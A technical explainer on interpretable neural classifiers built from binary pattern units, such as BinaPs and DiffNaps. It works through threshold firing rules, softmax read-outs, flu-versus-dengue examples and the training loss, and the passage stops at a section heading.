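# Interpretable-by-design classifiers with binary pattern layers, and what their transparency costs in accuracy

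## Readable classifiers and patterns in binary data

An interpretable-by-design classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories and whose workings a person can follow by reading the model itself. One family of these models consists of small neural networks. Each unit in the hidden layer (a *pattern unit*) detects one short list of features, such as the symptoms {fever, cough, fatigue}, and a final layer (the *read-out*) decides the category from the patterns present in the case. These restrictions can make the network less accurate than an unrestricted one. The main question about these models is how much accuracy they lose and what the reader gains in exchange.

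### The parts of a classifier

A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes based on a description of the case. For example, it might take a patient's symptoms and return "flu", "cold" or "allergy". A computer learns the rule from examples with known answers. Since a rule can score well on the examples it was trained on by memorising them, researchers set some examples aside before training and test the rule on those. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained models on 9,847 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, and tested them on 4,352 others.

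About 11% of those patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would have been right 89% of the time. For lopsided data like these, researchers often prefer a measure called AUC, which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A neural network builds its rule out of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. For example, a unit might have weights of 0.8 for fever, 0.5 for cough and 0.9 for fatigue, a bias of -1, and an activation that outputs 1 for a positive total and 0 otherwise. Fever and cough together give 0.8 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.3, so the unit outputs 1. Fever alone gives -0.2, so it outputs 0.

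A linear classifier computes just one weighted sum per class. Suppose fever adds 1.5 to the score for flu and nothing to the scores for cold and allergy, while cough adds 0.5 to flu and 1 to cold. A patient with both symptoms then scores 2 for flu, 1 for cold and 0 for allergy. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Here that gives 67% for flu, 24% for cold and 9% for allergy.

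An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a small hidden layer. If 100 yes-or-no symptoms have to pass through ten hidden units, the network cannot store each answer separately. It does better by using regularities in the data, such as the fact that fever and cough usually occur together.

### Explaining a network or reading it

Most neural networks stack many layers of units, and hardly any of their weights have a meaning that a person could state. Researchers can either train such a network first and explain it afterwards, usually with a simpler model that imitates it, or restrict the network from the start so that a person can read what it computes.

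Caruana and colleagues describe a research project from the mid-1990s that shows why people want readable classifiers. The project compared models that predicted deaths from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear classifier. But the project also tried a model made of readable rules, and one of its rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The rule matched the data because doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that treatment.

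The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could fix that fault, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they worried about faults they had not found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care, and the networks would then recommend sending them home too. So the project settled for logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma effect, but as a single visible weight that anyone could change from negative to positive.

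In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation of a neural network is no substitute for a readable classifier, because the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the network in every case, it would be equivalent to the network, and nobody would need the original. And if an explanation is right in 90% of cases, readers can't tell which 10% to distrust.

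An explanation can match a model's predictions well and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race at all, since race could help to predict the scores merely because it correlates with age and criminal history.

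Rudin's logical point is sound, but it shows only that an approximate explanation is wrong somewhere, not necessarily where it matters. A rough explanation of the pneumonia networks might well have exposed the asthma rule. The COMPAS case is more serious because the explanation may be wrong about which features the decision rests on, which is what a reader wants to know. Rudin adds that a readable model usually loses no accuracy on tables of meaningful features, but only measurements can settle this.

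The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that set out to fully explain large, already trained networks have turned to more practical aims, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) and Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Features like asthma, which predict the answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use, are called shortcuts. Researchers have to search for them in opaque models. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, generates candidate features, writes each as a true-or-false expression and records the training texts for which it is true. A readable model's own features are the list of candidates, so researchers don't have to generate one, but they still have to read the list and notice any odd entries.

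### Patterns and support

The readable networks in question work on binary data, in which every feature is either 1 or 0. A patient has a fever or does not; a shopping basket contains milk or does not. Here are five invented patients:

| Patient | Fever | Cough | Fatigue | Rash | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | flu |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | flu |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | other |
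| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | other |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | other |

A *pattern* is a set of features that tend to occur together. A row contains the pattern if it has a 1 for every feature in the set, whatever its other entries are. Patient C's row contains {fever, cough, fatigue} even though it also has a 1 for rash. The *support* of a pattern is the number of rows that contain it. The pattern {fever, cough, fatigue} has a support of three (A, B and C), and {fever, rash} has a support of two (C and D).

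An analyst who knows the diagnoses can also ask whether a pattern belongs to a class. Both flu patients have {fever, cough, fatigue}, as does one of the three others, so two of the three patients with the pattern have flu. When a class is rare, how common a pattern is in each class and how common each class is among patients with the pattern can favor different classes. For example, ten of 1,000 patients might have flu, with fever in nine of those ten and in 99 of the other 990. Fever is then nine times as common among the flu patients, yet only 9 of the 108 patients with fever have flu. Walter, Fischer and Vreeken (2023), in *Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search*, count a pattern as typical of a class only if it is most common in that class and that class is the most likely one among the rows that contain it.

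The obvious way to find patterns is to list all those whose support reaches some minimum. In the table above, a minimum of three returns seven patterns, all parts of one finding: fever, cough and fatigue singly, the three pairs, and the full triple. This happens with any data, because a row that contains a pattern also contains every part of it. A single frequent pattern of ten features adds 1,022 smaller ones that are at least as frequent. Raising the minimum shortens the list but removes the rarest patterns first, and the analyst may be looking for a rare combination of genes. Fischer and Vreeken (2021), in *Differentiable Pattern Set Mining*, write that such searches "swamp the analyst" with results that are mostly redundant or spurious.

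Researchers therefore turned from single patterns to small *sets* of patterns that together describe the data without repetition. In the table, {fever, cough, fatigue} accounts for nine of the thirteen 1s, and once it is in the set, the smaller patterns within it add nothing. But good sets are much harder to find than frequent patterns. Four features allow 15 patterns and 32,768 sets of patterns. Ten features allow 1,023 patterns, and the number of possible sets has 308 digits. Older methods built the set one pattern at a time, which limited them to a few hundred features and did not always keep the set small. On records of 340,183 Belgian traffic accidents with 468 features, one of these methods, Slim, took 21 hours and returned 12,261 patterns.

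### From BinaPs to DiffInt

Fischer and Vreeken used a neural network for the search. Their method, BinaPs ("Binary Pattern Networks"), is an autoencoder in which each hidden unit stands for one pattern. It uses no class labels and learns its patterns by trying to rebuild each row of the data from the patterns the row contains. On the accident records it returned 78 patterns in six minutes. On genetic data with 226,623 features it found 42 in nine minutes, while three older methods ran out of time or memory. Walter and colleagues then attached a linear classifier to the hidden layer, so that training also rewards patterns that tell the classes apart. Their method, DiffNaps, was published at the AAAI conference in March 2024. *DiffVersify* (Chataing and colleagues, 2024) added a coverage term to the training and decoded the patterns from the trained weights by matrix factorisation, where earlier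 networks applied a cut-off. The newest of these methods is DiffInt, introduced in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026). Its hidden units stand for ranges of numerical values, so the data do not have to be converted to 0s and 1s. It flags unusual records and does not assign classes, so its results bear on classifiers only indirectly.

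Walter and colleagues built DiffNaps chiefly for biology. They divide machine learning into prediction, which aims for the best performance, and discovery, which aims for relations an expert can understand, and they place DiffNaps in the second group. This affects how their results should be read. If three genes always become active together in tumours, one is enough for prediction, but a biologist wants to know about all three.

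Walter and colleagues planted known patterns in artificial data and scored each method by how much of those patterns it recovered. Decision trees and rule learners scored poorly. They could still classify new cases well, because they can stop at a single gene if it is enough to predict the class.

The scores on real data are also easy to misread. Walter and colleagues report an AUC that measures how much of each class the patterns cover as the analyst requires patterns increasingly specific to that class. DiffNaps scores 0.91 on this measure for 222 samples of tumour and healthy breast tissue with some 20,000 genes each. This score is not comparable to the pneumonia networks' AUC of 0.86, which measures how well they rank patients by risk, and it does not measure accuracy on held-out data.

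### Three ways to lose accuracy

When a readable network is less accurate than an opaque one, it can lose accuracy at three points, and each needs a different remedy.

The *expressive cost* is the accuracy lost because the restricted network cannot represent a better rule. A pattern is like a shopping list on which every line means "buy this", so it cannot express "butter or margarine, but not both". Walter and colleagues name mutually exclusive features as a relation that their patterns cannot capture.

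The *optimisation cost* is the accuracy lost because training fails to find the best rule that the network can represent. A commuter who changes one turn at a time, and keeps only the changes that save time, can miss a faster route in a similar way. If the fastest route differs in three turns, and each change alone makes the trip longer, the commuter never finds it. Fischer and Vreeken suspect that something similar happened to Desc, another older method, when it returned only short patterns from a DNA dataset. Gradient training, which adjusts all the weights in small steps, can also get stuck, and BinaPs adds randomness to help it escape.

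The *rounding cost* is the accuracy lost when the 0s and 1s shown to the reader replace the continuous weights from training. Rounding turns a weight of 0.4 into 0 and a weight of 0.6 into 1, which makes the classifier easier to read but also changes it. Walter and colleagues leave the read-out weights unrounded during training because earlier studies had found that rounding the last layer of a network hurts performance. They round them only afterwards, to decide which patterns to list under which class.

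In an invented example, the best possible rule of any kind classifies 90% of held-out cases correctly, the best rule that a pattern network can represent classifies 87%, the trained network 85%, and the rounded version shown to the reader 82%. Three points are lost to the limits of what the network can represent, two to imperfect training and three to rounding. An experiment that compares only the rounded model with an opaque rival can at best measure the eight-point total, because the rival may itself fall short of the best possible rule. The designer cannot learn from such a comparison whether to allow richer patterns, train differently or round less.

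## From input features to a class: the pattern layer and the linear read-out

A DiffNaps network classifies a case in two steps. The pattern layer, which has the same design in BinaPs, turns the case's features into a 0 or 1 for each pattern. The read-out then turns these values into a probability for each class. Both steps are easy to do by hand, and doing so shows where a reader can make mistakes.

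### The firing rule

An analyst must first convert continuous measurements to binary values by choosing a threshold for each feature. For the breast tissue data, Walter and colleagues set each gene to 1 in roughly the quarter of samples where it was most active and to 0 in the rest.

Each pattern unit has one weight *w* for every feature *x*. The weight is 1 if the feature belongs to the unit's pattern and 0 if it does not. With *m* features, the unit first computes

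*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

Each product is 1 only if the feature is part of the pattern and the case has it, so *s* is the number of the pattern's features that are present. The unit then adds a bias *b*, which is a whole number no higher than -1, and outputs

*z* = round(clamp(*s* + *b*, 0, 1))

The clamp function replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. Since *s* + *b* is a whole number, the result is always 0 or 1 and needs no rounding. The unit outputs 1, or "fires", if *s* + *b* is at least 1. This happens when the number of features present from its pattern is at least the unit's firing threshold, *t* = 1 - *b*. For example, a unit with a bias of -4 needs five features.

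Training adjusts the bias in small steps, so it is usually not a whole number, and the network rounds it up before using it. A bias of -2.9 becomes -2, so the unit needs three features instead of four.

Fischer and Vreeken cap the bias at -1 so that no unit can fire on a single feature. Without the cap, a network with as many units as features could give each feature its own unit and copy its input without learning any combinations. In a classifier, though, the cap prevents a single feature from counting as evidence by itself, however predictive it is. With the pneumonia data, for instance, a pattern network could use asthma only in combination with another feature, and the effect of asthma might be spread over several patterns.

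### At least *t* of *k*

A unit with threshold *t* and a pattern of *k* features fires when at least *t* of those features are present. If *t* equals *k*, the unit is an AND and fires only when every feature is present. Fischer and Vreeken call their patterns "conjunctive", meaning ANDs, but they also count it as an advantage that the network learns how much of a pattern has to occur. Both descriptions are true of a unit only if its threshold happens to equal the length of its pattern.

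The difference can be large. Nine features can be present or absent in 512 combinations. An AND of all nine fires on only one of them, while a unit with the same nine features and a bias of -1 fires on the 502 that have at least two features present.

Both units have the same feature list. The table below gives five possible thresholds for a nine-feature pattern. In the fourth column, we assume that a case has the pattern but each feature has a 20% chance of going unrecorded. In the last, we assume nine unrelated features, each present in a quarter of all cases, as in the breast tissue data.

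| Firing threshold | Bias | Combinations that fire the unit, of 512 | Chance of firing when the pattern is there | Chance of firing on unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | -1 | 502 | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 3 | -2 | 466 | over 99.9% | 40% |
| 5 | -4 | 256 | 98% | 5% |
| 7 | -6 | 46 | 74% | 0.1% |
| 9 (AND) | -8 | 1 | 13% | 0.0004% |

Here, the AND misses 87% of the cases that have the pattern. A threshold of five of nine misses only 2% and raises a false alarm in 5% of unrelated cases. The flexible threshold is probably part of why DiffNaps copes well with missing data. When Walter and colleagues randomly deleted 20% of the features from the patterns they had planted, DiffNaps recovered the patterns almost as well as when they deleted none. A flexible threshold also suits shopping data. In online grocery orders, BinaPs found a pattern of dozens of fruits, which customers bought in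 arbitrary combinations, so hardly any basket would contain all of them.

The first row of the table is worrying because a unit with that threshold would fire in 70% of samples even if its nine genes were unrelated. Training discourages such units, since the decoder reconstructs the whole pattern whenever the unit fires and so gets the absent features wrong. But the feature list doesn't show how far training has raised the threshold. The patterns that DiffNaps found in breast tissue have nine genes on average, and Walter and colleagues report the number and length of these patterns but not their thresholds.

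The AND reading is correct for patterns of two features, because two is the lowest threshold the network allows. On two medical datasets with 45 and 131 features, patterns averaged about two features, so the AND reading should mostly be right there. As patterns get longer, the reader can infer less from the feature list about when the unit fires.

A pattern's support likewise differs from the number of rows on which its unit fires, because support counts only rows that have every feature in the pattern. Among the five invented patients from earlier, {fever, cough, fatigue, rash} has a support of one, since only patient C has all four symptoms, but a unit for this pattern with a bias of -1 would fire on four of the five patients. Walter and colleagues' AUC for real data counts coverage in the same way as support. The 0.91 for breast tissue therefore applies to the patterns as ANDs, although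 the units that feed the read-out may fire when far fewer of a pattern's features are present.

### Checklists in medicine

Doctors have long used rules of the form "at least *t* of *k*". Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity*, count the combinations of symptoms that satisfy the official criteria for various psychiatric disorders. They add up the ways of choosing exactly *t* symptoms, *t* + 1, and so on up to *k*. Generalised anxiety disorder requires three of six symptoms, which 42 combinations satisfy. Borderline personality disorder requires five of nine, which gives 256, as in the third row of the table above. Catatonia requires only three of twelve, which gives 4,017 of the 4,096 possible combinations. This is 98%, the same share as for the nine-feature unit with a bias of -1.

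A rule with a low threshold can still be useful if its features are rare. Most people have no signs of catatonia, so having three is remarkable. Whether two of nine features are informative likewise depends on how common the features are, which the analyst can check in the data.

Designers of readable classifiers have also used such rules on purpose. *MLIC* (2018), a method for learning classification rules, describes the checklists and scorecards common in medicine and finance as rules of this kind. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) includes a breast tumour classifier that checks whether at least five of eight cell measurements are at least 3. Its average error was 4.8% in cross-validation, which tests each tumour with a model trained without it. One pattern unit with eight features and a bias of -4 would compute the same rule. But a list of extracted patterns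 does not include the threshold, which the printed checklist gives at the start as "at least 5 of the following 8".

A single unit cannot represent some medical rules. *A review of dengue diagnostics and implications for surveillance and control* gives the World Health Organization's 2009 definition of dengue, which requires fever plus at least two of six other signs, such as rash, aches and a low white blood cell count. A unit with all seven features and a threshold of three would accept patients who meet this definition, but it would also accept someone with three of the other signs and no fever. All the features in a pattern have the same weight, so none of them can be compulsory unless all are. The network can still represent the definition with 15 AND units, one for fever and each possible pair of the other signs, but readers would then have to read 15 patterns instead of a one-sentence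 rule.

### A worked example: flu or dengue

The read-out has one weight for each combination of a class and a pattern. Walter and colleagues write these weights as a table *W*, with a row for each class and a column for each pattern, and keep them between 0 and 1. If *z* is the list of 0s and 1s from the pattern layer, the class probabilities are

*p* = softmax(*Wz*)

Since every entry of *z* is 0 or 1, each class's score in *Wz* is the sum of that class's weights for the patterns that are present.

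Here is an invented network with six symptoms as inputs, three patterns and two classes:

| Pattern | Features | Bias | The unit fires if the patient has | Weight for flu | Weight for dengue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fever, cough, fatigue | -2 | all three | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | rash, joint pain | -1 | both | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | fever, headache, fatigue, joint pain | -1 | any two of the four | 0.5 | 0.6 |

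Suppose a patient has fever, cough and fatigue. Unit A counts three features, adds its bias of -2 and gets 1, so it fires. Unit B counts none and gets -1, so it does not fire. Unit C counts fever and fatigue, adds its bias of -1 and gets 1, so it fires too. The list *z* is (1, 0, 1). Flu scores 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and dengue scores 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 65% for flu and 35% for dengue.

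A second patient has fever and a headache. Unit A counts one feature and unit B counts none, so neither fires. Unit C counts two and fires. Flu scores 0.5 and dengue scores 0.6, so the network diagnoses dengue, giving it a probability of 52%.

A reader who has the feature lists and class weights but not the biases might take each pattern for an AND. Because the second patient lacks fatigue and joint pain, this reader would conclude that pattern C is absent. With no pattern present, both classes would tie at 0. The reader therefore cannot explain the diagnosis of dengue, even though the feature lists and weights are correct.

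The network is small enough to list everything it can do. Six symptoms allow 64 different patients, and they fall into six groups:

| Patterns present | Possible patients | Score for flu | Score for dengue | Probability of flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 24 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 48% |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 33% |
| B and C | 12 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 31% |
| A and C | 6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 65% |
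| A, B and C | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 48% |

Unit C fires for 44 of the 64 possible patients, but would fire for only four if it were an AND. For 24 patients, the network predicts dengue while reading C as an AND gives a tie. The margins in this example are narrow, so the reader never predicts the opposite disease, but could if the weights on C were larger.

The full table also shows why the design is appealing. Two patients with the same patterns always get the same probabilities, so an analyst who knows the thresholds can fully explain any prediction by naming the patterns present and adding up their weights.

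### How to read the class weights

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. If both of C's weights were 0.3 higher, every probability in the table would stay the same. The effect of a pattern is therefore the difference between its weights for the two classes, and neither weight can be interpreted alone.

This difference determines how a pattern changes the odds. When the network gives flu 65% and dengue 35%, the odds of flu against dengue are about 1.8 to 1. Each pattern that is present multiplies these odds by *e* raised to the power of its weight for flu minus its weight for dengue. For A the difference is 0.7, which doubles the odds of flu. For B it is -0.7, which halves them. For C it is -0.1, which lowers them by about 10%. C is therefore weak evidence against flu, though someone who looked only at the flu column would take its weight of 0.5 for fairly good evidence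 of flu.

Readers can easily make this mistake with the lists of patterns that DiffNaps prints for each class. According to Walter and colleagues' appendix, DiffNaps lists a pattern under every class for which its weight exceeds a cut-off, regardless of its weights for the other classes. With a cut-off of 0.4, A would appear under flu, B under dengue, and C under both.

With three or more classes, a pattern listed under two of them can be informative. Suppose the network also had a class for allergy, and all three patterns had a weight of 0 for it. Pattern C would still barely distinguish flu from dengue, but it would multiply the odds of flu against allergy by 1.6 and those of dengue against allergy by 1.8. No single number would then describe the effect of C, so the reader would have to compare the classes in pairs. One of Walter and colleagues' datasets has 41 diseases, which form 820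 pairs.

#### Absent patterns

Walter and colleagues write that the read-out classifies cases by the presence and absence of patterns. An absent pattern has a 0 in the list *z*, so it adds nothing to any score. The absence of B makes dengue less likely only in the sense that dengue's score lacks the 0.8 that B would have added.

The DiffNaps read-out also has no constant term. Logistic regression usually has one, the intercept, which sets the prediction for a case with no notable features. In the pneumonia data, for example, the intercept could make survival the default. When no pattern is present, DiffNaps gives every class the same probability, which is 50% with two classes and 2.4% with 41. Training could imitate a default only by finding a pattern that nearly every case has. This slightly limits what the model can express, and it matters most for data with one very common class and many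 cases that match no pattern.

#### Overlapping patterns

Patterns A and C share fever and fatigue, so anyone who has all of A's features has two of C's, and C fires whenever A does. A doubles the odds of flu, but C always reduces them slightly at the same time, so together they multiply the odds by 1.8. A reader who considers the patterns one at a time would miss this.

Overlapping patterns can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the network had a fourth pattern, {fever, cough, fatigue, headache}, with a bias of -2 and the same class weights as A. The patient with fever, cough and fatigue would also activate it. Flu would score 2.3 and dengue 1.0, and the probability of flu would rise from 65% to 79%, even though the patient's symptoms haven't changed.

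Training can correct the total because the read-out learns all its weights together. It could halve the difference for each of the two similar patterns and return to 65%, but each pattern would then look only half as important as the evidence behind it justifies. The individual weights can therefore mislead even when the predictions are fine, as in logistic regression with correlated features.

Chataing and colleagues write that patterns may become redundant when the data are noisy and have many features and classes, leaving much of the data without any pattern. DiffVersify therefore penalises units with similar weights. It measures similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no features in common. Patterns A and C would score 0.58, and patterns B and C 0.35. The cosine does not depend on the thresholds, however, so it does not reflect the fact that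 C fires every time A does.

Some overlap between units is useful. Two units with the same four features, one with a threshold of two and the other with a threshold of four, would let the network give more weight to a complete match than to a partial one. But the reader would see only one pattern, because the two extracted feature lists are identical.

Overlapping patterns can together represent relations that no single pattern can, such as "butter or margarine, but not both". Suppose all shoppers buy bread and the network has three units, each of which requires both of its features: {butter, bread}, {margarine, bread} and {butter, margarine}. The first two have a weight of 0.4 for the class "yes" and 0 for "no". The third has 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". A basket with just one of the two spreads scores 0.4 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A basket with both scores 0.8 for "yes" and 1 for "no", so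 the answer is "no". A basket with neither gives a tie, because no pattern is present. Apart from that tie, the network gets the relation right, but the reader has to work it out from six weights.

### How pattern units differ from similar units

#### The units of ordinary binary networks

Most networks with binary weights use -1 and +1. Engineers developed these networks to save memory and computing time, and the units are much harder to interpret. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines such a unit as one that multiplies each input by -1 or +1, adds the products and a whole-number bias, and fires if the total is at least 0.

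No feature can have a weight of 0, so every unit involves every feature. In the six-symptom example, a unit could have weights of +1 for fever, cough and fatigue, weights of -1 for rash, joint pain and headache, and a bias of -3. It would fire only for a patient who has the first three symptoms and none of the others. With a bias of -2, it would also fire if there were one deviation, such as a missing cough or an additional rash. Yang and colleagues rewrite these units as "at least *k* of *n*" conditions, like those of a pattern unit, except that the *n* conditions can require a feature to be absent as well as present. For the breast tissue data, each unit would have some 20,000 conditions, while a pattern has nine genes on average.

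Fischer and Vreeken tried ordinary binary networks on data with planted patterns and found no evident relation between the weights and the patterns, so binary weights alone do not make a network readable. Weights of 0 matter more, because they let a unit leave features out.

A computer can check properties of a -1/+1 network that a person could not. Yang and colleagues tested whether small changes to an input could change the network's answer. In 99% of the benchmark cases where no such change exists, their software proved it, and a separate program can verify the proofs.

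Some networks also use -1 and +1 for the inputs. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026), -1 stands for "false", and a unit outputs the sign of its weighted sum. If fever has a positive weight, its absence therefore lowers the sum and counts against firing, whereas in a pattern unit an absent fever adds nothing to the count.

#### Clauses

A clause is the basic unit of a Tsetlin machine, a rule-based classifier. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) defines it as an AND over any selection of features and negated features. For example, "fever and cough and no rash" is a clause. A pattern unit, by contrast, can express "no rash" only if the analyst adds a column to the data with a 1 for every patient without a rash.

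Clauses have no threshold, so replacing unit C from the example, which fires on any two of four symptoms, would take six clauses, one for each pair. Replacing a unit that requires five of nine features would take 126. Decision trees have the same problem, as *MLIC* points out, and a tree for five of nine would need 252 leaves. The best argument for thresholds in pattern networks is that one unit can replace a very long list of exact rules, although this helps readers only if they know the threshold.

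The two designs also handle evidence against a class differently. In a Tsetlin machine, half of a class's clauses vote for it and half vote against it (*Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine*, 2025). In DiffNaps, no pattern can lower the score for flu, so evidence against flu can only raise the scores of other diseases.

An ordinary clause votes only when all its conditions hold. The *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (2025) gives a partly matched clause a proportionally smaller vote. A pattern unit can also switch on when some of its features are missing, but it then contributes as much as it would for a full match. Unit C, for example, adds the same weights whether a patient has two of its symptoms or all four.

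#### Interval units

The units of DiffInt come closer to an AND. Diop and Plantevit check each feature against its range and multiply the results, so a single value far outside its range almost switches the unit off. The units' outputs always add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. This also means that a record outside every range can't produce a list of 0s, although it would in a pattern layer. If all its values are far outside the ranges, it produces nearly the same fixed list of numbers as any other such record.

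#### Logistic regression on the raw features

The DiffNaps read-out is similar to a logistic regression, as Walter and colleagues note, but its inputs are patterns. A logistic regression on the symptoms would give cough a single weight, so a cough would change the odds of flu by the same factor for every patient.

In the pattern network, the effect of a cough depends on the other symptoms. For a patient with fever and fatigue, only unit C fires, and the probability of flu is 48%. Adding a cough completes pattern A and raises the probability to 65%. For a patient with fever alone, adding a cough changes nothing, since unit A still lacks fatigue and only one symptom still counts toward unit C. Weights on the separate symptoms cannot reproduce both results.

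Unlike the pattern model, logistic regression can use a single informative feature, count a feature against a class and set a default with its intercept. Neither model can represent everything the other can, and which is more accurate depends on whether the classes differ in single features or in combinations of features. For a reader, the main difference is length. On the breast tissue data, a logistic regression could have some 20,000 weights, one for each gene, while DiffNaps returned 146 patterns.

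## How the network is trained and how patterns are extracted from it

The flu and dengue example started from finished feature lists, thresholds and class weights. A real network has to learn these from data by gradient training, which changes every weight a little at a time. Binary weights can't be trained this way directly because they can't take values between 0 and 1. BinaPs and DiffNaps therefore store a continuous weight between 0 and 1 for every feature in every pattern unit, and convert these weights into 0s and 1s each time they process data.

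### One training step

Training repeats the same five operations many times:

1. Draw the binary weights. Each continuous weight is the probability of drawing a 1, so a weight of 0.9 becomes 1 nine times out of ten.
2. Find the patterns. The program takes a batch of rows (32 or 64 in BinaPs) and computes which units fire on each row.
3. Compute the outputs. From the patterns present, a decoder reconstructs the row, and in DiffNaps the read-out also gives each class a probability.
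4. Compute the loss, a single number that adds up the errors in these outputs and some penalties on the weights.
5. Change the continuous weights and biases slightly to lower the loss, and clip any that have left their permitted range.

The program then discards the binary weights and draws new ones for the next batch. Fischer and Vreeken go through most datasets ten times. For their genetic data, with 2,504 people in batches of 32, that comes to about 790 steps.

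During training, a unit has no single feature list because it draws its pattern again at each step. Suppose its weights are 0.95 for fever, 0.9 for cough, 0.45 for fatigue and 0 for everything else. It draws {fever, cough} in 47% of steps, all three symptoms in 38%, and something else, such as fever alone, in the other 15%.

In BinaPs, every weight starts at 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of features, so each unit draws one feature on average. Since a unit needs at least two features to fire, only about 26% of the units can fire in the first step. The random draws also make the units differ. Without them, all units would give the same outputs, receive the same corrections and stay identical.

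### The shared decoder

The decoder uses the same binary weights as the pattern layer, in the opposite direction. For each feature, it counts how many of the patterns present contain that feature and outputs 1 if the count is at least one. The reconstruction is therefore the union of the patterns present. If a patient has the patterns {fever, cough, fatigue} and {rash, joint pain}, the decoder returns all five symptoms.

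The decoder shares the encoder's weights, so the features that make a unit fire are also the features it adds to the reconstruction. With separate weights, a unit could fire on fever and cough but add rash and joint pain, and its feature list would describe only half of what it does. Sharing weights also means that a badly chosen list causes reconstruction errors. For example, a unit with the list {fever, cough, rash} and a threshold of two fires on every patient with fever and cough and adds a rash for each of them, though most of them don't have one.

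DiffInt doesn't have this link, because Diop and Plantevit use a separate decoder with a hidden layer of 128 units. A reader can see which ranges of values activate an interval unit, but can't tell from those ranges what the unit contributes to the reconstruction.

### The loss

Let *x* be a row, *x̂* its reconstruction, *y* its true class and *p* the predicted class probabilities. Let *E* stand for the continuous weights of the pattern layer and *W* for the class weights. The DiffNaps loss is

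*L* = Σ [*R*(*x*, *x̂*) + *λC*(*y*, *p*)] + *S*(*E*) + *B*(*E*) + *B*(*W*)

The sum runs over all rows. *R* is the reconstruction error, *C* the classification error and *λ* its weight. *S* penalises long patterns and *B* penalises weights that are far from both 0 and 1. Walter and colleagues print the formula with the arguments of *R* and *C* swapped, so that the reconstruction error compares classes and the classification error compares rows. Chataing and colleagues print both terms correctly.

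#### The reconstruction error

Binary data often consist mostly of 0s. If a row has 100 features and five of them are 1, a network that always outputs 0 gets 95% of the entries right without having found any pattern. Fischer and Vreeken therefore weight the two kinds of error by the density *α*, the share of 1s in the whole dataset. A missed 1 has weight 1 - *α* and a false 1 has weight *α*. At a density of 5%, these weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so a missed 1 counts 19 times as much as a false 1. For this row, an output of all 0s then has a loss of 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 and an output of all 1s has a loss of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, so neither trivial output has an advantage over the other.

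This weighting also determines how closely features must be related to share a pattern. Suppose a unit fires on some rows, a share *q* of these rows has a certain feature, and no other unit accounts for that feature. Leaving the feature out of the pattern adds *q*(1 - *α*) per row to the loss through missed 1s, and including it adds (1 - *q*)*α* through false 1s. The difference is *q* - *α*, so including the feature lowers the loss whenever *q* is greater than *α*.

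At a density of 5%, a feature is worth including if it occurs in just 6% of the rows on which the unit fires. If milk is in 30% of all shopping baskets, it is therefore worth including in almost any pattern, whether or not it has anything to do with the other products. In the breast tissue data, by contrast, each gene is set to 1 in roughly a quarter of the samples, so the density is also about a quarter, and a gene is worth including only if it is more common among the rows with the pattern than it is overall. The shared decoder thus guarantees that the features of a pattern belong together only when all features are about equally common. Otherwise, only the other units and the penalty on length can keep common features out.

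#### The classification error

DiffNaps measures classification error with cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. In the earlier example, the patient with fever, cough and fatigue got 65% for flu and 35% for dengue. The error is -ln 0.65 = 0.43 if the patient has flu and -ln 0.35 = 1.05 if the patient has dengue. A confident wrong answer gives a much larger error, such as 4.6 when the true class gets a probability of 1%.

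The reconstruction error is summed over all features, while the classification error does not depend on the number of features. For data on 20,000 genes in which a quarter of the values are 1, an output of all 0s gives a reconstruction error of 3,750 per sample, while guessing between two classes gives a classification error of 0.69. The weight *λ* compensates for this difference. The size of the reconstruction error varies widely between datasets, so Walter and colleagues set *λ* separately for each, raising it until the classification error stops improving.

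#### The two penalties

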